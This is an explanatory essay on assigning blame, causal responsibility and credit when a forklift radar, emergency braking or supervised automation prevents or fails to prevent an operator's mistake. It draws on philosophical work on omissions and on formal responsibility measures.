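# Blame and credit when a supervised machine prevents, or fails to prevent, an operator's mistake

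## Operators, machines that step in, and the meaning of blame and credit

In cars, aircraft, drones and warehouse trucks, a person and a machine increasingly share control, and either may be able to correct the other's mistake. This makes blame and credit harder to assign. When a driver without such help runs someone over, blame depends mostly on what the driver did. If a braking system could have stopped the car but did not, blame may also fall on the system, the company that built it or the employer that bought it. If the system does stop the car, somebody may deserve credit for preventing an injury. Most of the research concerns cars, but a warehouse forklift raises the same problems in a simpler setting.

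### A forklift with an automatic stop

A forklift operator reverses out of an aisle towards a colleague she has not seen. A radar at the rear of the truck can apply the brakes without her. If the radar detects the colleague and the truck stops before hitting him, that is a successful intervention. If the radar does not react and the truck hits him, that is a missed intervention. In a wrong intervention, the operator makes no mistake and the path behind her is clear, but the radar reacts to something harmless, the truck brakes hard, and its raised load slides off onto a person standing nearby. In another version, the forklift drives itself and fails to notice the colleague, while a person at a desk supervises it with a stop button in reach.

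Suppose the operator makes 10 errors in every 10,000 manoeuvres, each of which would hit someone, and the stop catches nine errors in ten. Over 10,000 manoeuvres, the stop prevents nine collisions and lets one through. If she reverses 50 times a shift, that is one collision every 200 shifts, or about one in a working year. This estimate assumes that she errs no more often with the stop than without it, but complacency (monitoring a machine less than the task requires because it usually works) could make her err more. Wrong interventions need a separate count because they happen when she has made no error.

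The example is close to a product on sale. *Safety when reversing*, from the forklift maker Linde Material Handling, describes a radar that brakes a reversing truck to a standstill and a release button that lets the driver override it. Linde cites German figures according to which about two-thirds of all personal accidents with industrial trucks happen during reversing. The system's sensors detect static objects at truck speeds of up to 15 km/h, but they detect moving people only when the truck is at walking speed.

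Real systems also fail in both of the ways described in the example. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, tested ultrasonic and radar sensors for *RR1084 Forklift truck reverse sensor systems assessment* and found that they stopped the truck when they detected an obstruction. But some configurations left blind spots through which a pedestrian could approach undetected, and badly positioned sensors produced many false detections.

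Sometimes a machine fails to intervene even though it is working as designed. Linde Material Handling's *Linde 120 Series User manual* (2021) describes a related device that keeps a stationary truck from moving off when something moves behind it. On the factory setting, the device ignores a person who has stood still for one second. Heavy rain can switch it off, and objects swirling in the air can immobilise the truck needlessly. Linde warns that responsibility for safe operation "always lies with the driver". The device is not designed to protect a colleague who stops behind the truck to read a label, but an operator who has seen it work a hundred times may not know that.

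### Protective systems and supervised automation

A forklift with a radar and a forklift that drives itself differ in who performs the task and who stands by to correct it. A protective system monitors a human operator and can warn, brake, steer or stop when the operator errs. Under supervised automation, the machine performs the task and a person watches, ready to take over. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, used the same division in their experiments, with a primary driver who drives and a secondary driver who may override. They define a missed intervention as the primary driver's error followed by the secondary driver's failure to act. In what they call a "Bad Intervention", the secondary driver swerves a correctly driven car into a pedestrian. Both scenarios end in a crash, so the experiments don't cover successful interventions or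 the credit for them.

Automatic emergency braking is the most common protective system on the road. In Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, the head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA is quoted as saying in November 2026 that it is standard on almost all light vehicles and "prevents countless crashes". The agency nonetheless wants to give carmakers more time to meet a stricter performance standard. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that it proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, after systems on 2025 models struggled in tests at high speed and in low light. The systems also sometimes brake when they shouldn't. Land Line, which writes for truckers, describes an open federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks,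 prompted by 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a travel lane.

Protective systems differ in how much authority they have over the operator. Hyster (2025) offers a forklift camera that recognises pedestrians up to five metres away and can optionally slow the truck gradually to get the operator's attention, but the operator "remains in ultimate control". Linde's radar overrides the operator's command and stops the truck. Toyota's Guardian concept goes further and combines the driver's inputs with the system's. As Toyota presented it in 2019, the driver would control the car except when the system anticipated a crash and corrected course together with the driver. Toyota's *Automated Driving* still lists Guardian as part of the company's approach.

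Toyota modeled Guardian on envelope protection in aircraft, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits whatever the pilot does with the controls. Toyota says a modern fighter jet's flight control system translates the pilot's intent thousands of times a second. Such a system still counts as protective because the pilot does the flying. But it acts continuously, so an investigator may find no single moment when it stepped in. That makes "missed" and "wrong" harder to apply to it than to a forklift's brake.

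Partial driving automation is a familiar example of supervised automation. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. Another example is a delivery drone that flies its own route while a person monitors it from a control room. Woven Capital's *Third Wave Automation Announces Technology Partnership With the Raymond Corporation* (2026), an investor's announcement, describes self-driving forklifts supervised by a remote operator, who typically manages up to ten trucks and can "intervene in seconds".

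The engineering body SAE International publishes the standard vocabulary for automation in road vehicles. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automation into six levels by the roles of the person and the machine.

| Level | Name | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
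| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches continuously and corrects |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives and handles its own failures, within set conditions | Need not take over within those conditions |
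| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere | Need not take over |

The scale measures sustained driving, so most protective systems do not affect a car's level. SAE International leaves out emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a car with only emergency braking is at Level 0. Awad and colleagues put Guardian at Level 2 and Tesla's Autopilot at Level 3, which does not match SAE's usage. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) calls Autopilot "a Level 2 driver support feature". This matters for blame because a Level 2 driver has to notice trouble unprompted, while a Level 3 user may wait for a request to take over.

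Supervisors of industrial machines can be in either position too. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2026) defines the supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery as "remote non permanent surveillance". The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention, and the supervisor can only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. Supervising ten forklifts under these rules is a different job from watching a road, because the supervisor waits for alerts.

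### Protected and supervising at once

A driver can supervise one machine while being backed up by another. SAE International notes that vehicles at any level of automation may have crash avoidance features. On a motorway with partial automation engaged, the driver supervises the machine that steers, and emergency braking is there in case both fail to respond to the queue ahead. Toyota designed Guardian to back up either a human driver or another company's self-driving system. If a car with all these layers hits something, the steering automation has made an error, and the driver and the braking system have each missed an intervention.

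George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that most commercial driving automation operates at Level 2, which leaves drivers legally responsible while they do less of the driving. In the study, 24 people used a simulator in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, a silent failure that only the driver could correct.

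The simulator let the driver and the automation share the wheel in two ways. Under traded control, a push on the wheel above a small threshold (0.2 newton metres) gave the driver full authority, and the automation began to take it back once the driver had eased off for more than a second. Under haptic shared control, both applied force to the wheel at the same time. It is fairly clear who was steering at any moment under traded control, but under shared control both determine the car's path, and a driver can correct the machine and resist its correction in a single movement. The less a driver felt that the car understood her intentions, the more she and the automation tended to steer against each other, although the researchers consider the results preliminary because the group was so small and uniform.

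### Seconds, metres and no undoing

These machines are embodied, meaning they act on the physical world through a body with mass and speed, so their errors injure people. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, cites federal figures of more than 1,000 severe forklift injuries in the United States in 2022–23, including 196 amputations.

A forklift moving at 15 km/h covers 4.2 metres every second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the maximum Linde Material Handling gives for its radar, it needs 1.4 seconds and 2.9 metres to stop. If a remote supervisor takes two seconds to see the danger and press the button, the truck travels more than 8 metres before braking begins. A response within "seconds" therefore gives little protection to a person a few metres away. The European Union requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the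 supervisor orders.

The action also can't be undone. An office worker who accepts a bad suggestion from software can often delete it, but an operator can't reverse the dropping of a load. Even a stop meant to prevent harm carries a risk. Linde Material Handling's *Increased protection for people and objects when reversing* (2024) explains that Linde adjusts the braking to the height of the lift, and this risk is presumably one reason.

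### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose an investigator asks who was responsible for the load that fell when the radar braked needlessly. One answer is purely causal. Causal responsibility depends on how much an act or omission changed the outcome, and without the braking the load would have stayed on the forks. That is true even if the radar was the best on the market and nobody was careless. More than one thing can be causally responsible. If the victim was standing under the raised load, his position also made a difference. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, forbids anyone to stand or pass there.

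Role responsibility is what a person's job requires before anything has gone wrong. The supervisor of the self-driving forklift must respond to alerts and stop the truck. If no alert came, and the job did not include constant watching, he may have done everything his role required while his colleague was lying on the floor. An operator in the seat has a more demanding role, because OSHA requires the driver to look in the direction of travel and keep a clear view of the path. That duty remains when the truck is fitted with radar. Neglecting a role does not end it either. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

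Blame adds a judgement of fault to one of causation. When a machine fails to intervene, an operator can cause an accident without being at fault for it. Suppose two operators each reverse a truck into a colleague after the radar fails to react. The first was reading her phone. The second had checked behind her, but the colleague stepped out from a rack too late for anyone to stop. Reversing made the same difference to the outcome in both cases, but only the first operator is plainly at fault.

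People can also blame an act that did no harm. On the example's numbers, nine out of ten operators who reverse without looking will injure nobody because the stop works, but they acted no better than the tenth. OSHA requires refresher training for an operator after either an accident or a near miss. Near misses are also becoming easier to find. MH&L's *Pedestrian Detection Event Dashboard* (2026) describes a Yale product that logs each time a pedestrian comes within about 3, 10 or 16 feet of a truck, so that managers can coach the operators.

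Credit is the judgement that a good outcome, including a harm avoided, is owed to someone or something. It applies when an intervention succeeds, and it depends on what would have happened without that intervention. If the operator had already begun to brake and would have stopped in time, the radar prevented nothing. Otherwise, the harm avoided is owed to the radar, and perhaps through it to the engineers who designed it or the manager who paid for it. A log entry that places a pedestrian three feet from the truck is not enough to establish whether the operator would have stopped in time.

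Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment, and it can fall on a party that did nothing morally wrong. In the example of the fallen load, many legal systems could make the maker pay for the damage if its product was defective, even if its engineers took every reasonable care. Linde, the maker, warns that responsibility always lies with the driver, but a court need not treat that warning as final when deciding who pays.

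People who read about a crash may not distinguish blame from causal responsibility. Awad and colleagues asked participants about each separately, found no significant difference between the answers, and pooled them. Their stories were short and ended with a pedestrian's death, and most included at least one obvious error, so participants had little reason to answer the two questions differently. A story in which a careful operator hits someone she could not have seen would be a better test.

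## How a failure to act can count as a cause

When the radar fails to react and the truck hits the colleague, the radar's failure seems to be one of the causes. But countless other people and things also did nothing. A visitor passing the gate did not run in and pull the colleague aside, and the plant manager, who was at home, did not phone the operator just before she reversed. Either act would have prevented the injury. An account of missed interventions has to explain why the radar's failure to react is a cause of the injury and the visitor's failure to step in is not.

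### Why the radar and not the passer-by

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, illustrates the same puzzle with a houseplant. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Most people would say that Barry's omission was a cause of the plant's death and that Carlos's wasn't. Yet the two omissions don't differ physically, since neither man gave the plant any water. Only Barry had promised to, and it is hard to see how a promise could make a causal difference to a plant. So it seems that either omissions never cause anything, or far more of them do than common sense allows.

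Under the usual counterfactual test, something is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) describes the common law's version for omissions, in which a failure to act is a cause if acting would have prevented the result. The radar's failure to brake passes this test, because braking would have stopped the truck. The problem is that Carlos's and the passer-by's failures to act pass it too.

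The philosophers David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett accept that consequence. They hold that Carlos's omission is a cause, but one that people rarely have reason to mention. McGrath objects that Alice, if asked, would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death. Conversational tact can explain why someone doesn't mention a truth, but it can't easily explain why someone sincerely believes a falsehood. Pointing out to Alice that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it doesn't help, because she already knows that, and it only makes the test look doubtful.

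The legal philosopher Michael Moore, by contrast, holds that omissions are "literally nothing at all" and so cause nothing, as Stark reports. A truck that hits a leg transfers energy to it, but a brake that never engages transfers none. Moore thinks that when courts ask whether acting would have prevented the harm, they are asking about something that matters to responsibility but isn't causation.

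The same puzzle arises for this view in different terms. Helen Beebee, another philosopher who denies that omissions are causes, suggests that people confuse causing an event with explaining it. Barry's omission would then explain the plant's death without causing it. McGrath replies that Carlos's omission explains the death equally well on Beebee's account, so Beebee still needs a reason for leaving him out.

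Moore's view also fits safety equipment badly. Suppose someone unplugs the radar in the morning. The only relevant effect of this act is to remove something that would have prevented a collision. Philosophers call this double prevention. No energy passes from the plug to the colleague's leg. But if unplugging the radar causes nothing, then sabotaging a safety device causes nothing, which few people would accept. Stark argues that at least some non-interventions must count as causes if causation is to be useful in criminal law.

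Many of a machine's omissions also begin with something a person did. An installer mounts a sensor badly, or an engineer chooses the factory setting that makes Linde's device ignore anyone who has stood still for a second. Stark makes a similar point about people, using the case of Perry, a mother who put her child in the bath, left the room to send a message and did not return in time to stop him drowning. A headline said she had "killed" him. The word may seem apt partly because she did several things that led up to the death, besides failing to come back.

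### Norms that select causes

McGrath's solution is to treat causation by omission as partly normative. Roughly, an omission counts as a cause only if the missing event was supposed to happen. Barry, unlike Carlos, was supposed to water the plant. Similarly, the radar was on the truck to brake for people, and the passer-by had no such job.

The main objection is that causation is a natural relation, like one thing being next to another, and norms exert no physical force. Stark notes that his duty to feed his cat cannot alter the physical universe, so it cannot contribute physically to the cat's malnourishment. He suspects that when people say an omission caused a result, they may only mean that somebody ought to answer for it. That would make the reasoning circular. An investigator would call the silent radar a cause of the injury only because the employer already seemed to be at fault, and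 would then blame the employer because the radar caused the injury.

McGrath thinks the objection loses its force because the norm need not be a moral one. A smoke alarm is supposed to sound when there is smoke, but nobody accuses an alarm with a flat battery of wrongdoing. Specifications and job descriptions can settle what a radar or a supervisor was supposed to do before anyone asks about fault, which avoids the circularity in most cases. An exception is a radar that doesn't respond to a motionless colleague. It does what its designers intended but perhaps not what the operator reasonably expected, so what it was supposed to do depends on whose expectation counts.

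For an accident investigation, it seems best to use both the counterfactual test and norms. The counterfactual test excludes omissions that made no difference, such as a radar's failure to sound an alarm that could not have stopped the truck in time. An enormous number of omissions remain, and investigators can use norms to identify the few worth investigating.

### Whether one failure cancels another

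If the radar's silence is a cause, the operator might argue that it replaces her own error as the cause. Stark discusses a hypothetical case with the same structure. One man slashes another with a knife, and the wound becomes infected. The doctor on duty, a sworn enemy of the victim, withholds the antibiotics that would have saved him. Andrew Simester, whose theory Stark examines, holds that the attacker and the doctor both caused the death, and that the doctor's omission cannot relieve the attacker of causal responsibility. The attack led to the death through a chain of physical reactions, which the doctor only failed to interrupt.

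On Simester's view, the forklift operator who reversed into her colleague caused the injury whatever the radar did. Stark is not convinced that an omission can never cut off an earlier actor's responsibility. He prefers the familiar approach, in which a court first finds everything that made a difference and then considers whether a later event should cut off responsibility. The court could then at least consider whether a backup's failure was extraordinary enough to matter. It is not extraordinary for a radar with known blind spots to miss a pedestrian, so the two approaches probably give the same result for an ordinary missed intervention.

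It can be hard to prove that acting would have prevented the harm. In 2020 an English appeal court quashed the manslaughter conviction of Ceon Broughton, whose girlfriend had died after taking drugs he supplied. Rasiah (2024), in *Causation in homicide*, explains that she would have had a 90% chance of surviving with medical help. The court held that this was not enough to prove that his failure to get help was a significant cause of her death. The forklift's stop catches nine errors in ten, so a prosecutor who relied on that figure alone would face the same difficulty against someone who had switched it off. Civil cases generally require only that a cause be more probable than not, as Douer and Meyer (2023) note in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. A prosecutor in a forklift case might have evidence that was missing in Broughton's, because engineers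 can restage a collision with the radar switched on.

### Degrees of responsibility

The counterfactual test gives only a yes or a no. Computer scientists have tried to turn it into a number with structural causal models, which describe a situation as a set of variables and equations. The analyst can set one variable by hand and recalculate the rest. For the forklift, let B be 1 if the operator brakes in time and 0 if she doesn't, and let R be the same for the radar. With the colleague in the truck's path, the collision C is

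C = (1 − B) × (1 − R)

If neither brakes, C is 1. Changing either B or R to 1 makes C equal 0, so each failure to brake is necessary for the collision.

The simple test goes wrong when there is a backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so the test implies that her throw was not a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired this by allowing the analyst to change other facts first. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have depended on Suzy, and that is enough to make her throw a cause. (Further conditions prevent Billy's throw from counting too.)

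*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any single vote for her is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each vote for her is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1.

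In the forklift's missed intervention, k is 0 for both the operator and the radar, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees needn't add up to one, because they aren't shares. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Still, the measure matches some ordinary judgements. Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than two rival models did.

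The formula doesn't solve the puzzle of the passer-by, because if an analyst added a variable for him to the equation above, his inaction would also have a degree of 1. The analyst has to decide which omissions belong in the model before calculating anything. Judgements about what is normal also affect the result. Suzy's degree is 1 if the analyst may suppose that Billy's perfectly aimed rock somehow misses, and 1/2 if that is too far-fetched to allow. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later version of the approach, her degree depends explicitly on a ranking of how normal the situations are.

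Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the operator reverses without looking while her colleague is in the way, and she correctly believes that the radar catches nine errors in ten. There is a 0.1 chance of a collision for which her degree of responsibility is 1, so her degree of blame is 0.1. The result changes if the calculation uses what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. A lawyer would judge the doctor by the documented facts. If the operator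 should have known that the radar ignores people who stand still, and her colleague was standing still, her degree of blame is 1.

### Blame as added risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the risk an action adds. They compare the probability of harm after the action with its probability after an alternative, and call the increase δ (delta), counting any decrease as zero. They then reduce δ if the safer alternative would have cost the agent more:

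blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much cost can reduce blame. A large N makes cost almost irrelevant. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result. This discount for cost explains why people don't blame a man for failing to save a stranger when he could only have done so by giving up his own life.

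Suppose the operator switches the stop off because it keeps braking needlessly. On the example's numbers, the risk of a collision rises from 1 to 10 in 10,000 manoeuvres, so δ is 0.0010 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. If the needless braking causes her 20 units of trouble, her blameworthiness falls to 0.0009 × 0.8 = 0.00072 when N is 100, and to 0.00088 when N is 1,000. The theory does not fix N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective.

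The result looks tiny because it describes one manoeuvre. Over a working year of 10,000 independent manoeuvres, the chance of at least one collision is about 63% with the stop on and nearly 100% with it off, a difference of about 0.37. Over ten years a collision is almost certain either way, so the difference nearly vanishes, even though turning the stop off raises the expected number of collisions from 10 to 100. An investigator who uses this measure therefore has to specify the harm carefully, because "this collision" and "any collision in ten years" produce very different results for the same decision.

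A good backup also lowers the operator's blameworthiness score. With her colleague behind the truck, reversing without looking raises the chance of a collision from 0 to 1 if there is no radar, but only to 0.1 if the radar works. With a perfect radar, her score would be zero however careless she was. A score of zero is acceptable as a measure of how much she added to the risk of a collision, but not as a judgment of her conduct.

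Two parties can also each fail to act because they count on the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar problem among fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each has low blameworthiness if he justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway, because his own restraint would then change little. Yet the group, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1. Likewise, an employer may leave a radar broken because operators nearly always look, while an operator doesn't look because she thinks the radar works. The employer adds 0.0009 to the risk of a collision in each manoeuvre. Given what the operator believes, she adds only 0.1, even when someone is behind her. Together they could have made the collision almost impossible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question of how to divide a group's blame among its members to further work.

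### An operator who always follows the machine

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, object that the 1/(k+1) measure applies to a known set of actions with a known outcome, whereas designers need to know how much a person will contribute over many uncertain events. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable something is. If Z is the action finally carried out and Y stands for everything the machine sensed, concluded and selected, the human's causal responsibility is

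Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's part is known. In the model, that remaining uncertainty can come only from the human. The result is 1 if the action is independent of the machine and 0 if the machine's part completely determines the action.

Suppose the radar reacts in 20 of every 100 reversals and stops the truck each time. In the other 80, the operator stops on her own 8 times. The uncertainty about whether the truck stops, H(Z), is then about 0.86 bits, and the uncertainty that remains once the radar's output is known, H(Z | Y), is about 0.38 bits. Her responsibility is the second divided by the first, or 0.44. If she never stops on her own, anyone who knows the radar's output also knows what the truck will do, and her responsibility is zero.

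Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies targets and a human who decides whether to engage them. They proved that a rational operator's responsibility falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from harmless objects. In their numerical example, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human. The operator always makes the final decision in this system, so she can have the formal power to override the machine and still have almost no causal influence. Her responsibility rises again if she and the designers value the outcomes very differently, because she then has reason to disregard the machine's advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) later found in a laboratory test that the model could also predict how people behave.

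*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real dairy control room where sensors alert the operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports that a full tank is empty. If the operator acts on the false alert, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. If he leaves to check a tank that really is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

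The alerts are right 99.975% of the time, and operators estimate that their own judgement is right about 90% of the time. If an alert indicates that the tank is empty but the operator thinks it is full, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Obeying the alert then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. An operator who minimises expected cost therefore always obeys. Because the sensor determines what he does, his causal responsibility is zero. Managers at the dairy nonetheless held the operator fully responsible for a ruined tank.

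Chockler and Halpern's measure supports the managers on causation. The milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button, so his degree of responsibility for that loss is 1. This is compatible with the ResQu result, which concerns whether he added anything to the sensor's signals across his whole pattern of work, not whether he could have saved a single tank.

Neither result establishes whether he was at fault. An operator gets a ResQu score of zero whether he obeys because he has weighed the odds or because he notices nothing but the alert. The forklift operator who relies on the radar for all stopping also gets zero, although her job requires her to look. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable, so it fits a learner or a tired driver poorly.

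For single events, Douer and Meyer later proposed other measures. When a car brakes without the driver's involvement, they set the human's contribution to the outcome at zero. When the human chose the action, they measure how reasonable the choice was by dividing e^U for that action by e^U for the best available action, where U is expected utility. If reversing without looking was two units worse than looking, its reasonableness is e^−2, or about 0.14. This is closer to a measure of fault than ResQu is, but it depends heavily on the scale used for utility. Doubling all the utilities lowers the score for the same choice to about 0.02.

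### Holding a machine to what it should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI system that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They call an error avoidable if a person working alone would not have made it, and assign responsibility for it to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging. If a person working alone would have made the same error, they call it inevitable. Responsibility then goes to the person if the AI flagged the case, and to the AI and the designers if it didn't.

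Qi and colleagues assign the AI responsibility for inevitable errors it did not flag, because it ought always to consider whether human help might reduce the chance of harm. This rule departs from every counterfactual test, since asking for help would, by definition, not have changed the outcome.

They tried the scheme on chest X-rays, using a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The AI and its designers were thus responsible for 156 errors, more than half of which would have happened anyway. Without a real doctor, these counts illustrate the method but are not evidence about what happens in clinics.

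The scheme suits the self-driving forklift supervised from a desk. If the truck hits someone without sending an alert, and a person in charge would have stopped in time, the error was avoidable and the truck and its designers are responsible for it. If the victim stepped out too late for anyone to stop, the truck and its designers are still responsible for the missing alert. Holding them responsible is reasonable as a criticism of the alert system but odd as an explanation of the injury, which the alert could not have prevented.

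The rule for flagged cases is harder to defend. Suppose the truck alerts its supervisor one second before impact, too late for any human to avoid the collision. The scheme would still hold the supervisor responsible, because the truck flagged the case and left the decision to him. A moving truck can't wait for a supervisor the way an X-ray can wait for a doctor, so a version of the scheme for machines would need to count an alert only if it leaves enough time to act.

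### Joint failure and joint rescue

The equation for the forklift collision also covers rescues. The colleague is safe whenever at least one party brakes in time. The table gives Chockler and Halpern's degrees for each combination when the colleague is in the truck's path.

| Operator brakes | Radar brakes | Outcome | Operator's degree | Radar's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Collision | 1 | 1 |
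| No | Yes | Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the operator and the radar both fail to brake, the collision depends on each of them, because either could have prevented it alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If both brake, the analyst has to remove the radar's braking before the rescue depends on the operator's, so k is 1 and her degree is 1/2. The gap between the two cases grows with each added safeguard. With three safeguards that would each have been enough, each has a degree of 1 if all fail and 1/3 if all work. Engineers want the degrees to be low when the safeguards work. Chockler and Halpern point out that no single component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome.

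The half shares assume that both actions take effect at the same time. If the radar has already stopped the truck when the operator's foot reaches the pedal, the case resembles that of Suzy and Billy, and only the radar's braking caused the rescue.

The asymmetry gives some reason to blame each party fully for a crash but divide the credit for a rescue. An operator who failed to look can't excuse herself by blaming the silent radar, because her own braking would have been enough, nor can the maker of a defective radar excuse itself by blaming her. But after a joint rescue, neither party can truthfully claim that the colleague would have been hurt without its own contribution.

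But the pattern comes from how the outcome depends on the parties, not from whether the outcome is good or bad. Suppose an operator and an automated steering system both turn a truck towards a pedestrian, and either input alone would have made the truck hit him. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the injury. If these degrees determined blame, two parties who steered at someone would each deserve less blame than two who merely failed to brake. That can't be right, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury. The pattern can also reverse for good outcomes. If a delivery succeeds only because the operator and the automation both do their part, each has a degree of 1.

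The asymmetry also disappears under the Shapley value, a method from game theory that researchers have used to divide blame. It averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could be added. In a joint failure, only the second failure makes a difference, and each party comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. In a joint rescue, only the first action makes a difference, so each again gets 1/2. The Shapley value divides one outcome into shares that add up to one, whereas Chockler and Halpern's method measures how close each party was to being decisive. An argument for undivided blame and divided credit that relies on their numbers treats them as shares, which they were not meant to be.

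Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a different kind of asymmetry, between blame and praise. They compare a blamed action with every alternative the agent had, but a praised action only with the default, meaning what people would normally do. If leaving the stop on is the default, an operator earns no praise for leaving it on, although she would earn blame for switching it off. A manager who fits radars to a fleet that had none can earn praise, but much less if every other warehouse already has them. This asymmetry depends on what people expect of each other, and it would hold even if nobody else could have prevented the harm.

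So necessity supports the limited conclusion that, after a joint failure, neither party's failure excuses the other's. How much blame each deserves still depends on fault. After a joint rescue, it makes sense to divide the credit for the outcome, but less sense to divide the credit for what the operator did. She looked, saw her colleague and braked, as she would have needed to on a truck without a radar, and the radar's braking at the same moment doesn't reduce the credit she deserves for that.

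## When a machine can reasonably be expected to intervene

On McGrath's account, the radar's failure to brake is a cause of the injury only if the radar was supposed to brake. A specification often determines whether it was, but an operator may expect a machine to do more than its specification requires. How much her expectation matters depends on what kind it is and where she got it.

### Three kinds of expectation

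An operator who says "I expected the truck to stop" may mean that she had a predictive expectation, which is a belief that the machine will act, based on how it has behaved so far. She may instead mean that she had a functional expectation, which is a belief that the machine should act because its designers or a regulator gave it that function, as when a truck has radar so that it can stop. Or she may be describing invited reliance, which means that a maker, dealer, trainer or employer led her to count on the machine.

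All three usually hold when a colleague walks behind a reversing truck. Some hold without the others when a feature works in practice but the maker disclaims it. Suppose a car has braked for every cyclist in two years, although the maker warns in the manual that the system may not detect them. The driver has good reason to predict that it will brake again, but not to claim that braking for cyclists is part of its job. If it fails one day, her surprise is fair, but she can less easily say that the maker let her down. Her complaint would be stronger if the dealer had shown her the car stopping for a dummy on a bicycle, because a warning deep in a manual doesn't obviously cancel a demonstration.

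The opposite case is a feature that a maker advertises but that doesn't work reliably. Suppose a maker advertises that its car will brake for pedestrians at night, but the owner has twice had to brake for one herself. Detecting pedestrians is still the system's job, and the maker still invited her to rely on it. But she now knows that it may fail, so if she relies on it a third time, she knowingly takes a risk. A friend who borrows the car and has seen only the advertisement has a better excuse. The maker is equally at fault for the false promise in both cases, so the operator's excuse can change without affecting the maker's blame.

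| Case | Does experience suggest it will act? | Is acting its job? | Did someone invite reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that has always braked for cyclists, against the manual | Yes | No | Only if a dealer or trainer did |
| Advertised night braking that the owner has seen fail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forklift radar with an "out of order" tag | No | Yes | No |

An operator's experience with a machine is also weaker evidence of its reliability than it feels. In the forklift example, the operator makes ten dangerous errors in a working year and the radar catches nine in ten. The chance that it catches her first nine errors in a row is 0.9^9, or about 39%, so she could easily go most of a year without seeing it miss. A good record is also evidence only about the kinds of situation that produced it. If the radar has always stopped the forklift for colleagues who were walking, that is no evidence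 that it will stop for one who is standing still.

The operator's prediction of what the machine would do matters mainly for judging whether she acted sensibly, given what she had seen. An investigator needs to know the machine's function to judge whether it fell short. Whoever invited the operator to rely on the machine should answer for her mistaken belief. Courts use similar ideas in their tests of what consumers expect from a product and of when a party takes on a duty to people who rely on that party.

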